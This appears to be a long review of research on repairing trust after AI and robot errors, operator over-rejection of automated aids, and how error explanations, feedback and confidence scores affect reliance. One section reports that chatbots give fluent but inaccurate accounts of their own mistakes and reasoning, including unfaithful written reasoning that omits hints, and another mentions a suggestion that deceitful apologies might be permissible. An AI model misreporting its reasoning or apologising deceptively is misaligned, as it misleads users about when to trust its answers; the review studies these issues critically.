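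A small average effect could hide large effects in some situations, and individual results vary a great deal. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), justifying a mistake, promising to improve and denying the mistake all worked. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair at all. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, and found that compensation, the only one that gives the person something besides words, did best.

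### Regret and reasons

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, tested explanation and regret separately. Their 66 participants, mostly students, played a game resembling a first-person shooter, in which they had to return to base while short of ammunition. A robot teammate, secretly controlled by an experimenter, advised them three times on whether to take shelter or keep moving. Its first advice was correct. The second time, it reported no enemies and told them to move forward, and they ran into an enemy.

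The robot then admitted to every participant that its advice had been wrong. It told some of them nothing more, and told others that it had misclassified the enemy because he was carrying an ally's weapon, that it was "really sorry", or both. Participants rated their trust again after the third piece of advice, before learning whether that advice was correct.

Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error, then rose to 4.44. The table gives the test of that rise for each group.

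| What the robot added to its admission | Participants | p-value for the rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | .199 |
| Explanation | 18 | .142 |
| Regret | 16 | .056 |
| Explanation and regret | 18 | < .001 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that expressing regret was crucial and that an explanation strengthened its effect. But the group that heard both regret and an explanation had significantly lower trust than either group that heard only one, and this difference appeared before the robot had said anything about its error. The groups had been through the same events up to then, so the difference was probably due to chance. A group that happens to give unusually low ratings will tend to give higher ones next time, with or without an apology. The group that heard only the admission of error finished with higher trust than the group that heard both.

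Neither addition significantly affected how willing participants were to follow the third piece of advice. Their average willingness fell from 6.09 for the second piece to 4.43 for the third. These figures are uncertain because the paper describes a six-point scale, on which an average of 6.09 is impossible. Participants also only said what they would do, and did not have to take shelter when the game resumed.

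In interviews afterwards, some participants said the explanation made them more comfortable, while others became suspicious on hearing that the robot was working at the limit of its abilities. Their suspicion is reasonable, because if a borrowed weapon can fool the robot once, it can do so again, and an enemy has good reason to carry one.

An experiment at TU Dortmund, a German university, found more support for explanations. Its 261 participants used conversational AI agents that failed and then responded in ways meant to repair trust. Some agents apologised or asked follow-up questions, while others explained the particular output or showed how a different input would have changed it. Both approaches restored trust to a similar degree, but more people kept using the agents that gave explanations.

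The two experiments used different kinds of explanation. Learning a cause, such as a borrowed weapon, did not help Kox's participants judge the next piece of advice, whereas a counterfactual option may show users what to change in their next request. Users who saw such options may therefore have continued because they knew how to get a better result, whatever they thought about the failure. Whether they were right to continue depends on how good the agent's later answers were.

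Evidence on when to explain is mixed. Kox and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a robot's apology worked only if it came when the person next had to decide whether to trust the robot, but in their own experiment trust recovered after an immediate apology. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had people build LEGO cars with guidance from a language model. Trust was higher when the assistant communicated its mistakes than when it attempted no repair, and earlier messages tended to work better. An early message also lets the person fix the mistake before adding more bricks.

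### Accepting or shifting the blame

Kim and Song (2021), in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, tested whether an AI agent repairs trust better by blaming itself or something external when it apologises for bad advice. They had 193 people make 40 investment choices, in five rounds of eight, with advice from either a human-like or a machine-like agent. The agent built up trust, gave bad advice and then apologised. Trust recovered more when the human-like agent blamed itself and when the machine-like agent blamed something external.

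People may think a human-like agent can learn from a fault it admits, but that a machine's fault will persist. Belanche and colleagues found that people expected a robot's poor service to recur more than a person's, which fits this explanation. But an agent's appearance does not show whether anyone has corrected its program. If both agents gave the same advice from the same software, the difference in trust would come from their presentation, not from the chance of another error.

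In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study, the 37 participants thought AI agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others.

*Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the AI consulting business OwnYourAI, describes two experiments that measured reliance by how much people took advice into account. An AI or human adviser made accurate estimates, then a large error, and then apologised or did nothing. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance. When people were estimating weights, the AI regained more reliance by blaming an external cause than by blaming itself.

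The external cause given was that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images, and the internal cause was that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. Both give a user reason to expect another failure on a similar image. People therefore seem to have responded more to whether the cause was internal or external than to what it implied about later estimates. According to the same summary, the researchers accept that a deceitful apology might sometimes be permissible, for instance to keep users of a navigation aid calm. Such an apology might also keep them following a faulty aid.

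An honest explanation can also show that a system has different priorities from its user. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people ran into a hazard with a human or robot partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first by taking the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure repaired trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but explaining the choice repaired trust only in its ability. The lasting doubts about partners that chose the risk make sense, because a partner that knowingly accepts a risk on someone else's behalf will probably do so again. Participants reacted similarly to human and robot partners.

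### When the errors continue

When a system fails once and then works correctly, any message meant to repair trust is likely to appear successful. Esterwood and Robert therefore tested repeated failures in 2023 by having 240 people work on a task with a robot that made several mistakes. They compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises, none of which fully restored trust (Wadley, 2023, *Robots can't fully regain human trust after 3 mistakes*). *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that trust may have had too little time to recover between the robot's errors.

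In *Robot*, a press release from the University of Michigan School of Information, Esterwood warns that people may not give a robot the chance to show it has improved. Robert adds that workers may bypass the robot and do their own jobs less well as a result. This would be over-rejection if the robot had improved enough to be worth using. But trust that stays low after three errors is not in itself a mistake. An explanation that sounds convincing the first time should be less convincing after the same error recurs, because the user now knows that finding the cause did not fix the problem.

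*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which trust fell more when a robot failed after promising to improve than when it had not responded to its first failure. Some of this difference would occur even if users felt no resentment, because the promise raises their expectations. Suppose a robot errs on 25% of tasks, or 5% if someone has fixed it. A user who hears a promise and thinks there is a 50% chance of a fix expects errors on 15% of tasks. After another error, she should lower that chance to one in six and expect errors on about 22% of tasks. Her trust falls further than that of a user who heard no promise, assumed there had been no fix and expected 25% all along, though she still trusts the robot slightly more.

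### Three mistakes by a chatbot

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied which kind of apology people prefer from a chatbot. Their 162 online participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice. In one, it gave a reservation time that seemed to be in the wrong time zone. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked problem solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same. In the third, it cited a journal article that did not exist.

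Participants then chose between three types of apology, two at a time. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory one added a cause, and the empathic one added how the mistake might have affected Alice. Over nine choices, participants compared every pair for every mistake. The same successful correction followed each apology.

| Mistake | Cause in the explanatory apology | Preferred apology | Causes participants named themselves |
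|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | The chatbot did not account for the time zone | Explanatory | The user's input or behaviour (11.8%), missing information (10.8%) |
| Stereotyped career advice | Stereotypes and biases in the training data | Empathic | Programming (11.8%), the user's input or behaviour (10.3%), training data (9.2%) |
| Invented reference | The chatbot generates text from patterns without checking it | No clear preference | The user's input or behaviour (4.1%) |

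Overall, people preferred the explanatory apology to the empathic one and the empathic one to the rote one. For the reservation, the order was the same, and every difference was significant. For the career advice, the explanatory apology did not do significantly better than "I'm sorry" (p = .33), and some participants thought it made excuses for the chatbot's sexism. For the invented reference, the explanatory apology ranked first, but its lead over the rote apology (p = .04) was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

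The causes in the last column come from participants' written comments on the mistakes. Most comments did not name a cause. On the invented reference, about 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes, and about 18% expressed distrust. About 40% considered the career advice a minor mistake, and one of them called Alice "overly sensitive." Ashktorab and colleagues also found that people distinguished between the code, the programmers and the company when assigning responsibility, so it is less clear what a chatbot accepts when it takes the blame.

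These preferences do not show that explanations restore trust. Participants rated how much they would trust the chatbot after each kind of mistake, but not after each kind of apology. They were more willing to trust its next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the stereotype or the invented reference. About half of the reasons people gave for choosing an explanatory apology were about the explanation itself. Fewer than 5% were about greater trustworthiness, and 0.2% were about being more likely to use the chatbot again. The chatbot also apologized in every version of the study, and Alice was always satisfied with the correction.

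A user who prefers an explanation may still misjudge how much to rely on the next answer. The explanation for the invented reference gives Alice good reason to be more suspicious, because if the chatbot generates references without checking them, the replacement it offers in the same message could be invented too. Ashktorab and colleagues supplied a real article as the replacement, and Alice replied that it "sounds right," whereas someone who had learned from the explanation would have looked it up.

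### When the explanation is false

The researchers wrote all the explanations in the chatbot study, but a real chatbot generates its own when a user complains. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots produce apologies by echoing the kinds of things people say. An explanation produced this way could give a cause that usually accounts for such mistakes in people, or one common in writing about AI, even if it played no part in the chatbot's mistake.

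A chatbot may explain a mistake it did not make. Ashktorab and colleagues note that chatbots readily take responsibility for anything a user is unhappy with. If Alice had misremembered a correct reservation time, a chatbot might still have apologised and blamed the time zone. This could not happen with Dzindolet's contrast detector, because the experimenters knew which answers were wrong and supplied the reason themselves.

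A model's explanation of its own reasoning may not be accurate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was fluent, but it did not describe what the model had done.

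In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, and the study didn't ask either model to explain an error after a complaint. Researchers could test this by using a misleading hint to cause an error, telling the model that its answer was wrong, and checking whether it mentioned the hint.

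Unreliable explanations do not have to be random to mislead. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's errors have a passing cause, such as an ambiguous request, and 70% come from a lasting weakness. When the cause is passing, the chatbot says so 90% of the time, but it also blames a passing cause for 60% of the errors that come from a lasting weakness. The chance that the cause is passing when the chatbot says it is comes to:

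$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}\approx 0.39$$

After the explanation, the user should put the chance that the error had a temporary cause at 39%, up from 30%. A user who takes the explanation at face value will excuse the error completely, and will be wrong about six times in ten. If the chatbot blamed a temporary cause equally often for both kinds of error, its explanation should not change the user's estimate.

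A false explanation can also lead a user to check the wrong answers. If a chatbot blames a wrong booking on time zones when it had misread the date, she may start checking the times of flights abroad and stop checking the dates of local appointments. A simple apology would have been better, because it would have left her equally wary of both.

A chatbot's user is unlikely to notice when its explanation of an error is wrong. Kaufman's participants lost confidence in an automated car whose commentary was wrong, but they could compare the commentary with the road. A chatbot's user can often check the corrected answer but not the reason the first one was wrong. For example, she can confirm that the reservation is for six o'clock in New York, but not that the chatbot overlooked the time zone. The part of the message that identifies the mistake is therefore more useful to her than the part that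 explains it.

A notice listing what the model does badly would avoid some of this, because developers can base it on a record of errors. But it would describe the model's usual failures, and a user who wanted to know what caused a particular error would still have only the chatbot's own explanation.

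## Does making operators aware of their own biases reduce over-rejection?

A user decides whether to rely on an automated aid by comparing its accuracy with her own, and she may misjudge her own. Warnings, explanations and apologies are meant to change only what she thinks of the aid. Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time, and a user is right 75% of the time but thinks the figure is 90%. She will reject the aid even if she knows exactly how reliable it is and understands all its errors.

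Self-serving bias makes this kind of mistake likely, because someone who credits herself with every success and blames her failures on poor slides will overrate her eyesight. Self-confidence can also outweigh trust in the machine. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a game trusted an intelligent assistant more than others did but relied on it less.

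### Misjudging the better option, or refusing it

In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) sort bad decisions about automation by their cause. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise that she can choose between using the machine and doing the task by hand. In an appraisal error, she misjudges how good one of the options is. In an intent error, which they call an action error, she knowingly chooses the worse option.

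These errors need different remedies. A reminder that the aid exists can fix a recognition error. Students in the soldier experiments could not make this error because they were asked directly whose answers they wanted to be paid for. Accurate information about who performs better should fix an appraisal error but not an intent error.

An intent error can also be rational. A student who refuses the detector gives up a small sum in cafeteria coupons, but the satisfaction of being paid for her own work may be worth more to her. When a radiologist refuses a better program for the same reason, the radiologist gets the satisfaction and the patient risks a worse diagnosis. The case for correcting intent errors is therefore strongest where they harm someone other than the operator.

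### Telling people the score

The obvious remedy for an appraisal error is performance feedback, which tells people how many errors they and the aid have made. Early results were discouraging. In the experiments reported in 1999, 67% and 81% of students refused a better aid. Beck and colleagues reported in 2000 that 83% of participants in an experiment relied on themselves despite having a better aid. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite Victor Riley's 1996 finding that students favoured manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy.

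These figures show that over-rejection can persist despite feedback, though even more people might have refused the aid without it. The form of the feedback may matter too. He and colleagues describe a study by You and colleagues in which people's preference for an algorithm's advice weakened when they saw its past performance as a series of numbers rather than an average. You and colleagues attributed this to the extra mental effort. The result also fits the 2003 finding that a running score worked only for students who could not see the detector's individual answers.

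### Adding training to feedback

In 2007, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce reported an experiment that tested feedback alone and feedback combined with training. With neither, 84% of operators rejected an aid that was better than they were. With feedback alone, 55% did. With feedback and what the researchers called scenario training, 29% did.

The training walked operators through the reasoning of an optimal decision-maker. In a task like this, the aim is to get as many answers right as possible, and past errors are the best available guide to future ones. Operators should therefore rely on whichever has made fewer errors, themselves or the automated system, regardless of pride in their own work or annoyance at a particular mistake. They can see where their own reasoning differs from the example, so the training does not have to tell them that they are biased.

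The fall from 84% to 29% is large, and it is tempting to read it as 29 points of appraisal error that the feedback removed, 26 points of intent error that the training removed, and a remainder that resisted both. But some operators probably had both problems. Someone who wrongly thinks she is better than the aid, and would refuse it anyway, still refuses it after feedback has corrected her belief. If $a$ is the share of operators who misjudge which option is better, $i$ is the share who would refuse the aid even if they knew, and the two are independent, then:

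$$\text{share refusing} = 1-(1-a)(1-i)$$

If feedback removes every appraisal error, then $i$ is 55%, and $a$ must be about 64% for 84% of operators to refuse the aid without feedback. On these assumptions, nearly two thirds of operators had misjudged the aid or themselves, but correcting them changed the choices of fewer than a third of all operators.

If the training then worked only on intent, it cut $i$ from 55% to 29%. The same formula predicts that training without feedback would have left about 75% of operators refusing, because most would still have believed they were better than the aid. None of the three reported figures comes from a group trained without feedback, so they cannot test this prediction. If far fewer than 75% of such a group had refused, the training must have done something besides correcting intent.

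The training may have helped people use the feedback. An operator may accept that the aid made fewer errors over 200 slides but expect to do better on the next ten now that she has had practice. An example of someone using past errors to predict future ones could correct this appraisal error. Operators may also have learned from the training what the researchers wanted them to do. It is awkward to choose differently just after an experimenter has demonstrated the right way to choose. Operators might not behave the same way months later, when nobody is watching.

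The figures also cover only an aid that outperforms the operator. An operator who has learned to compare error counts should refuse an aid that performs worse than she does, but one who has only learned that good operators use automation will accept it. Dzindolet's explanation about shading failed this test in 2003. Scenario training is more likely to pass, because the reasoning it teaches leads to a different answer when the aid is worse, but a fall in over-rejection alone cannot show that it passes.

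### Competing with the machine

If so many people still reject the aid after feedback, something other than ignorance must be stopping them from using it. Beck, McKinney and colleagues proposed in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* (2009) that operators see the machine as a rival. They called an unwillingness to use automation for this reason a John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

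Researchers told every operator how many errors the operator and an automated device had made in a target-detection task. Some operators then chose between relying on the device and relying on their own performance, while others chose between the device and another person. The researchers expected those who could choose themselves to care more about outperforming the device. As predicted, these operators were more likely to reject a device that was better than the alternative, and less likely to rely on one that was worse.

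Having a personal stake made operators more likely to choose their own judgment over the detector's, which helped when the detector was poor and hurt when it was good. It did not make them better or worse at telling good detectors from poor ones. The shading explanation shifted choices the other way, towards the detector, whether the detector was good or poor.

Because everyone knew the error counts, Beck and colleagues attribute the difference to intent. This is likely but not certain, since an operator may expect her own performance to improve but not a stranger's. It is also unclear how much it matters that the helper is a machine. The experiment varied the alternative to the device and kept the device the same, so the same result could come from people who like being judged on their own work and would turn down a human helper just as readily. In the group's earlier experiments, students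 mentioned a duty to rely on themselves more often when the helper was another student than when it was the detector. To isolate rivalry with machines, researchers would have to let operators choose between themselves and a helper with a fixed record, and tell some that the helper is a machine and others that it is a person.

*The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (Cornelius, 2015), a thesis supervised by Beck at Appalachian State University, looked at how quickly people make intent errors. It used the common distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Participants made simulated firing decisions of the kind soldiers face in combat. Some had no aid, while others could take advice from a machine that never made a mistake. Each correct decision earned zero, three or six credit points, depending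 on the group.

People with the machine made fewer errors than people without it. They were also faster when they decided correctly but slower when they decided wrongly, so they apparently did not refuse a flawless machine on impulse. If people talk themselves into an intent error, telling them to stop and think may not prevent it, and could even give them time to find a reason.

There are more ordinary explanations, however. Working out an answer takes longer than accepting the machine's, so people who ignored the machine would be slow whatever their reason. Hard cases also take longer and lead to more errors. Cornelius measured how long people took but did not control it. Giving some participants a strict time limit and others a compulsory pause would show whether deliberation itself makes people more likely to reject the machine's answer.

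The number of credit points had no significant effect on any measure. If people refuse an aid because they value doing the work themselves, a larger reward for accuracy should make refusal less attractive, as Dzindolet and colleagues predicted in their framework. Credit points may have been too weak a reward to test this.

### Showing people that they overrate themselves

Most of this work comes from one group of researchers and one type of task. A study by He and colleagues took a different approach, based on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task also lack the skill to see how bad they are. They recruited 314 people online to answer difficult logic questions, each with a short passage and four possible answers, and analysed the results of the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They earned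 10 pence for every correct final answer. The AI was right on four questions in each batch of six, and participants got 57% right on average even with its help, so most would have earned more by always following it.

After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. The 101 who guessed too high had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who guessed correctly. He et al. conclude that overestimating themselves causes people to under-rely on the AI.

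The causation could easily run the other way, because people estimated how many of their final answers were right, and they gave those answers after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose two people both think they got four right. One accepted the AI's good advice and did get four, while the other rejected it and got two. Only the second counts as an overestimator. Excessive faith in oneself should also help people hold on to a correct answer when the AI is wrong, but overestimators were no more likely to do this than accurate estimators (27% against 41%, not a significant difference). This measure is rough, since the AI gave wrong advice only twice in each batch.

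Half the participants then had a tutorial on four more questions. It showed them the correct answer to each and, if they had got it wrong, explained why that answer was right and why theirs was not. The other half did the same questions without any feedback. Everyone then answered six more questions with the AI's help. The table shows how scores changed for those who had the tutorial, on relative AI reliance (accepting good advice after a wrong first answer) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer against bad advice).

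| Measure | 50 overestimators, before | After | 37 underestimators, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The tutorial appeared to help people who had overestimated themselves and badly hurt those who had underestimated themselves. All three declines among the underestimators were significant. The three gains among the overestimators missed the strict threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses, though two would have passed the usual one. Both groups also judged their own scores more accurately, with the average error across the two groups falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, hardly changed (3.00 before and 3.02 after).

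Much or all of this could have happened without a tutorial. People who underestimated their scores in the first batch had often been lucky, and luck does not usually last. In an extreme case where everyone has an even chance on each question, nobody learns anything, and everyone always estimates three out of six, those who score above three count as underestimators. They average 73% in the first batch and 50% in the second. Those who score below three rise from 27% to 50%. Across both groups, the average error in self-assessment falls from 1.36 questions to 0.94, a drop of 31%, compared with 32% in the experiment.

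The same problem affects the evidence that better self-assessment caused better reliance. He and colleagues found that among overestimators, the change in self-assessment accounted for 59% of the improvement in accuracy. But they calculated self-assessment by subtracting a person's actual score from her estimate. If she estimates four both times but gets two right the first time and four the second, her accuracy has improved and she no longer overestimates her score, even though her opinion of herself hasn't changed.

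Comparing how overestimators and underestimators changed with and without the tutorial could settle this, but He and colleagues reported those changes only for people who had it. When they compared everyone's second batch, none of the tutorial's effects on accuracy or the measures of reliance met their threshold. They suggest that one group's gains cancelled the other's losses, but a tutorial that did very little would give the same result.

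Their worry about underestimators is still reasonable for another reason. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, but on only a third of the questions in the rest of the experiment. A participant who got most of the four right and studied the feedback would have learned that she was better than she had thought, but she would also have thought the AI was less accurate than it was. Both would lead her to rely on it less. He and colleagues recommend that tutorials show the strengths of the person and the AI as well as their weaknesses. At the least, the AI should be wrong as often in the examples as it is in the actual task.

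### Naming the bias

Feedback, scenario training and the tutorial all work indirectly, by giving people their own results or an example to follow. It would be simpler to tell operators directly that people tend to abandon a good algorithm after seeing it err, or that they excuse their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. None of the experiments above isolates the effect of such a message.

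Telling operators that people in general overrate themselves has predictable weaknesses. An operator can agree and still consider herself an exception, whereas her own error count is harder to dismiss. A general message also reaches operators who don't overrate themselves. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and a trainer persuades every operator to lower her estimate of her own accuracy by ten points. An operator who is right 75% of the time but had believed 85% will now correctly use the aid. One who is right 85% of the time and knew it will now use the aid when she should not.

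Operators also have different biases. Dzindolet and colleagues recount that in Lee and Moray's study of a simulated pasteurisation plant, some people tended to favour manual control and others automation. A warning against rejecting automation is the wrong advice for someone who already relies on it too much.

A message about double standards might do better, because it does not favour either side. An operator could review a sample of her disagreements with the detector and apply one rule to both, either counting every error or excusing those that any competent judge would have made. Whichever of the two is really better should then usually come out ahead.

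## When does knowing why a system errs help people judge which advice to follow?

An operator who fairly compares her own error count with the aid's will usually rely on whichever of them is more accurate, but she may then follow the aid in every case or in none. She could do better by following it only in the kinds of cases where it is more accurate than she is. An explanation of the aid's errors might help her do this, or it might only make her follow the aid more often, whatever it advises.

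### Following more advice or better advice

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time. A good aid is right 90% of the time and a poor one 70%. Without an explanation she hands 20% of her decisions to the aid, and with one she hands over 60%, without regard to which cases the aid handles well. Her overall accuracy is then:

| | No explanation (20% handed over) | Explanation (60% handed over) |
|---|---|---|
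| Good aid | 82% | 86% |
| Poor aid | 78% | 74% |

The explanation raises the score by four points with the good aid and lowers it by four with the poor one. If it affects reliance on both equally, as in the 2003 experiment, it improves decisions on average only when more than half of aids are good. If poor aids were right only 50% of the time, the explanation would reduce the score by 12 points with each of them, and more than three quarters of aids would have to be good for it to help on average. The same explanation could therefore help an organisation that tests its aids before issuing them and harm one that does not.

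Now suppose the aid is right 95% of the time on open ground, which makes up 80% of cases, and 50% of the time in shadow, which makes up the rest. The operator is still right 80% of the time everywhere. If she always follows the aid, she will be right in 86% of cases. If she follows it only on open ground, she will be right in 92%. The extra six points come from the cases she takes over:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of cases taken over}\times(\text{own accuracy}-\text{aid's accuracy}) = 0.2\times(0.80-0.50)=0.06$$

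An explanation can help an operator judge which advice to follow only if it says where the errors occur, as "shadows confuse the program" does and "the program is not perfect" does not. She must also be able to recognise the shadows that matter and judge those scenes better than the aid does. If shadow cut her own accuracy to 50%, she would gain nothing by taking over. If she mistook shadow for open ground, or the reverse, in a third of scenes, she would be right 86% of the time, no better than if she always followed the aid. If she had the pattern backwards and followed the aid only in shadow, she would be right 74% of the time, which is worse than having no aid.

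Knowing that a program does badly in shadow would be enough for a user to doubt its advice there, even if she didn't know the cause. But knowing the cause may help her with cases nobody listed. If she knows that the program depends on contrast, she might also doubt it at dusk or in fog.

Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases with no explicit effect.

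People can also come to rely on a system more without getting better at judging its advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to reject its recommendations, especially when collateral damage would be high. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. More thoughtful evaluation might mean that participants got better at spotting unsound recommendations, or only that they considered each one for longer before accepting it. To tell which, researchers would need to compare how often participants accepted sound and unsound recommendations. Some participants may also have refused recommendations because they thought too many civilians would die, rather than because they doubted the system's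 accuracy.

### How simple must a pattern be?

People can learn from experience where a system fails if the pattern is simple enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line with an AI called Marvin. For each object, workers could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while the button earned nothing, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The workers could not learn to inspect the objects themselves, because the researchers had generated the correct answers from a random rule, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

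In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker learned to reject small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and learned to reject those too before realising that colour did not matter. This worker made far more mistakes before round 45 than after.

Workers earned less when Marvin's failures followed two rules (for example, red squares and small circles) rather than one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

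Workers also improved less when Marvin sometimes failed on objects that did not fit the rule. When it failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, workers' choices still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, their choices hardly improved, and only about half of the workers made the best choice.

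This last condition also paid workers little for learning the rule. A worker who knew it and accepted Marvin's advice on all the other objects would have earned an average of one cent for each, instead of four. She would also have lost 16 cents on about one in seven of them, and each loss would have suggested that she had the rule wrong. The errors of real systems often follow a pattern only loosely, so users may find the pattern hard to learn.

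The average person may learn less than these results suggest. Bansal and colleagues discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove careless participants, but some of those workers had probably tried and failed to find the pattern.

Knowing a failure condition can also let people prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which an AI directed units in simulated combat. The researchers had planted conditions that made the AI stop attacking, such as an enemy in the bottom left quadrant when the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood such a condition could use their own units to lure the enemy out of that quadrant. They performed better with the AI, although this may be because skilled players were better at both understanding it and fighting.

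Users' knowledge of a system's failures can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still harm the joint performance of users and the AI if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust the old version. Developers who explain a system's errors therefore have to revise the explanation when they change the system.

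### Describing where an AI fails

Developers can describe an AI's error patterns so that users don't have to discover them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements about an AI's accuracy on particular kinds of item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", without explaining the cause of the errors.

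The 225 participants each labelled 30 items. Depending on the task, they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the statements. The simulated AI was set to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. In the hotel task, the weak groups were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

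People who saw the statements were more accurate than people without an AI at judging reviews and identifying birds. They did no better on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers.

The statements helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, but people who also saw the statements did not. Participants could tell the woodpeckers apart without help, so they needed only to know when to ignore the AI. The operator in the example gains by taking over in shadow for the same reason.

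With the reviews, the improvement came mainly from items that had no statement. People may have taken the lack of a warning to mean the AI was reliable. That was a good guess in this experiment, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. But developers rarely know all of a system's weaknesses, and a partial list could lead users to trust the system too much in cases the list leaves out.

Participants could have made much better use of the statements about reviews. With only two possible answers, an AI that is right 20% of the time is useful if you do the opposite of what it recommends. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer in both weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right on average, or 87%. Participants did worse than if they had always followed the AI, which would have given 22, or 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether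 to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Telling participants to choose the other answer might have helped more than giving them a percentage.

The statements did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement with the woodpeckers.

### Disclosing reliability

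Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) examined the simpler question of whether soldiers use an aid more appropriately when they know how reliable it is. Their aid imitated a combat identification system, in which a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. If no reply comes back, the aid reports "unknown", which may mean the target is an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is not working.

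The 24 participants did a simulated version of the task with aids of different reliability, and the researchers told half of them how reliable each aid was. Those who were told adjusted more appropriately for the aid's reliability in how readily they identified a target as hostile. By contrast, Dzindolet's students had seen the detector's record over 100 slides but, once they had an explanation, relied equally on better and worse detectors. One possible reason is that the combat participants judged each target separately and could use the stated reliability to decide doubtful cases, while the students made a single choice between the detector's answers and their own. However, the combat study was small, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

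Information about an aid's errors may lead people to copy them instead of correcting for them. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Hollands describes research on a biased automated target detector. Participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Correcting for a detector that reports too many targets would have meant doubting its reports more, but participants seem to have relied on it more. This was not necessarily a mistake, because people detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whether it reported too many targets or too few.

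### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a system's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. It can help even if the user sees no pattern in the errors. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested such scores with 72 online workers, who predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model 75%.

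Some workers saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. They used the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, but not when its confidence was low. Workers who did not see the model's confidence used its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Showing confidence had the same effect when workers had to decide whether to use the prediction without seeing what it was.

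Trust therefore followed the model's accuracy from case to case, but the workers' final answers were no more accurate. The same people were hard for both the workers and the model to judge, and the workers were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so they could not improve the results by taking over the cases where its confidence was low. When the model was very confident, the workers usually agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few answers.

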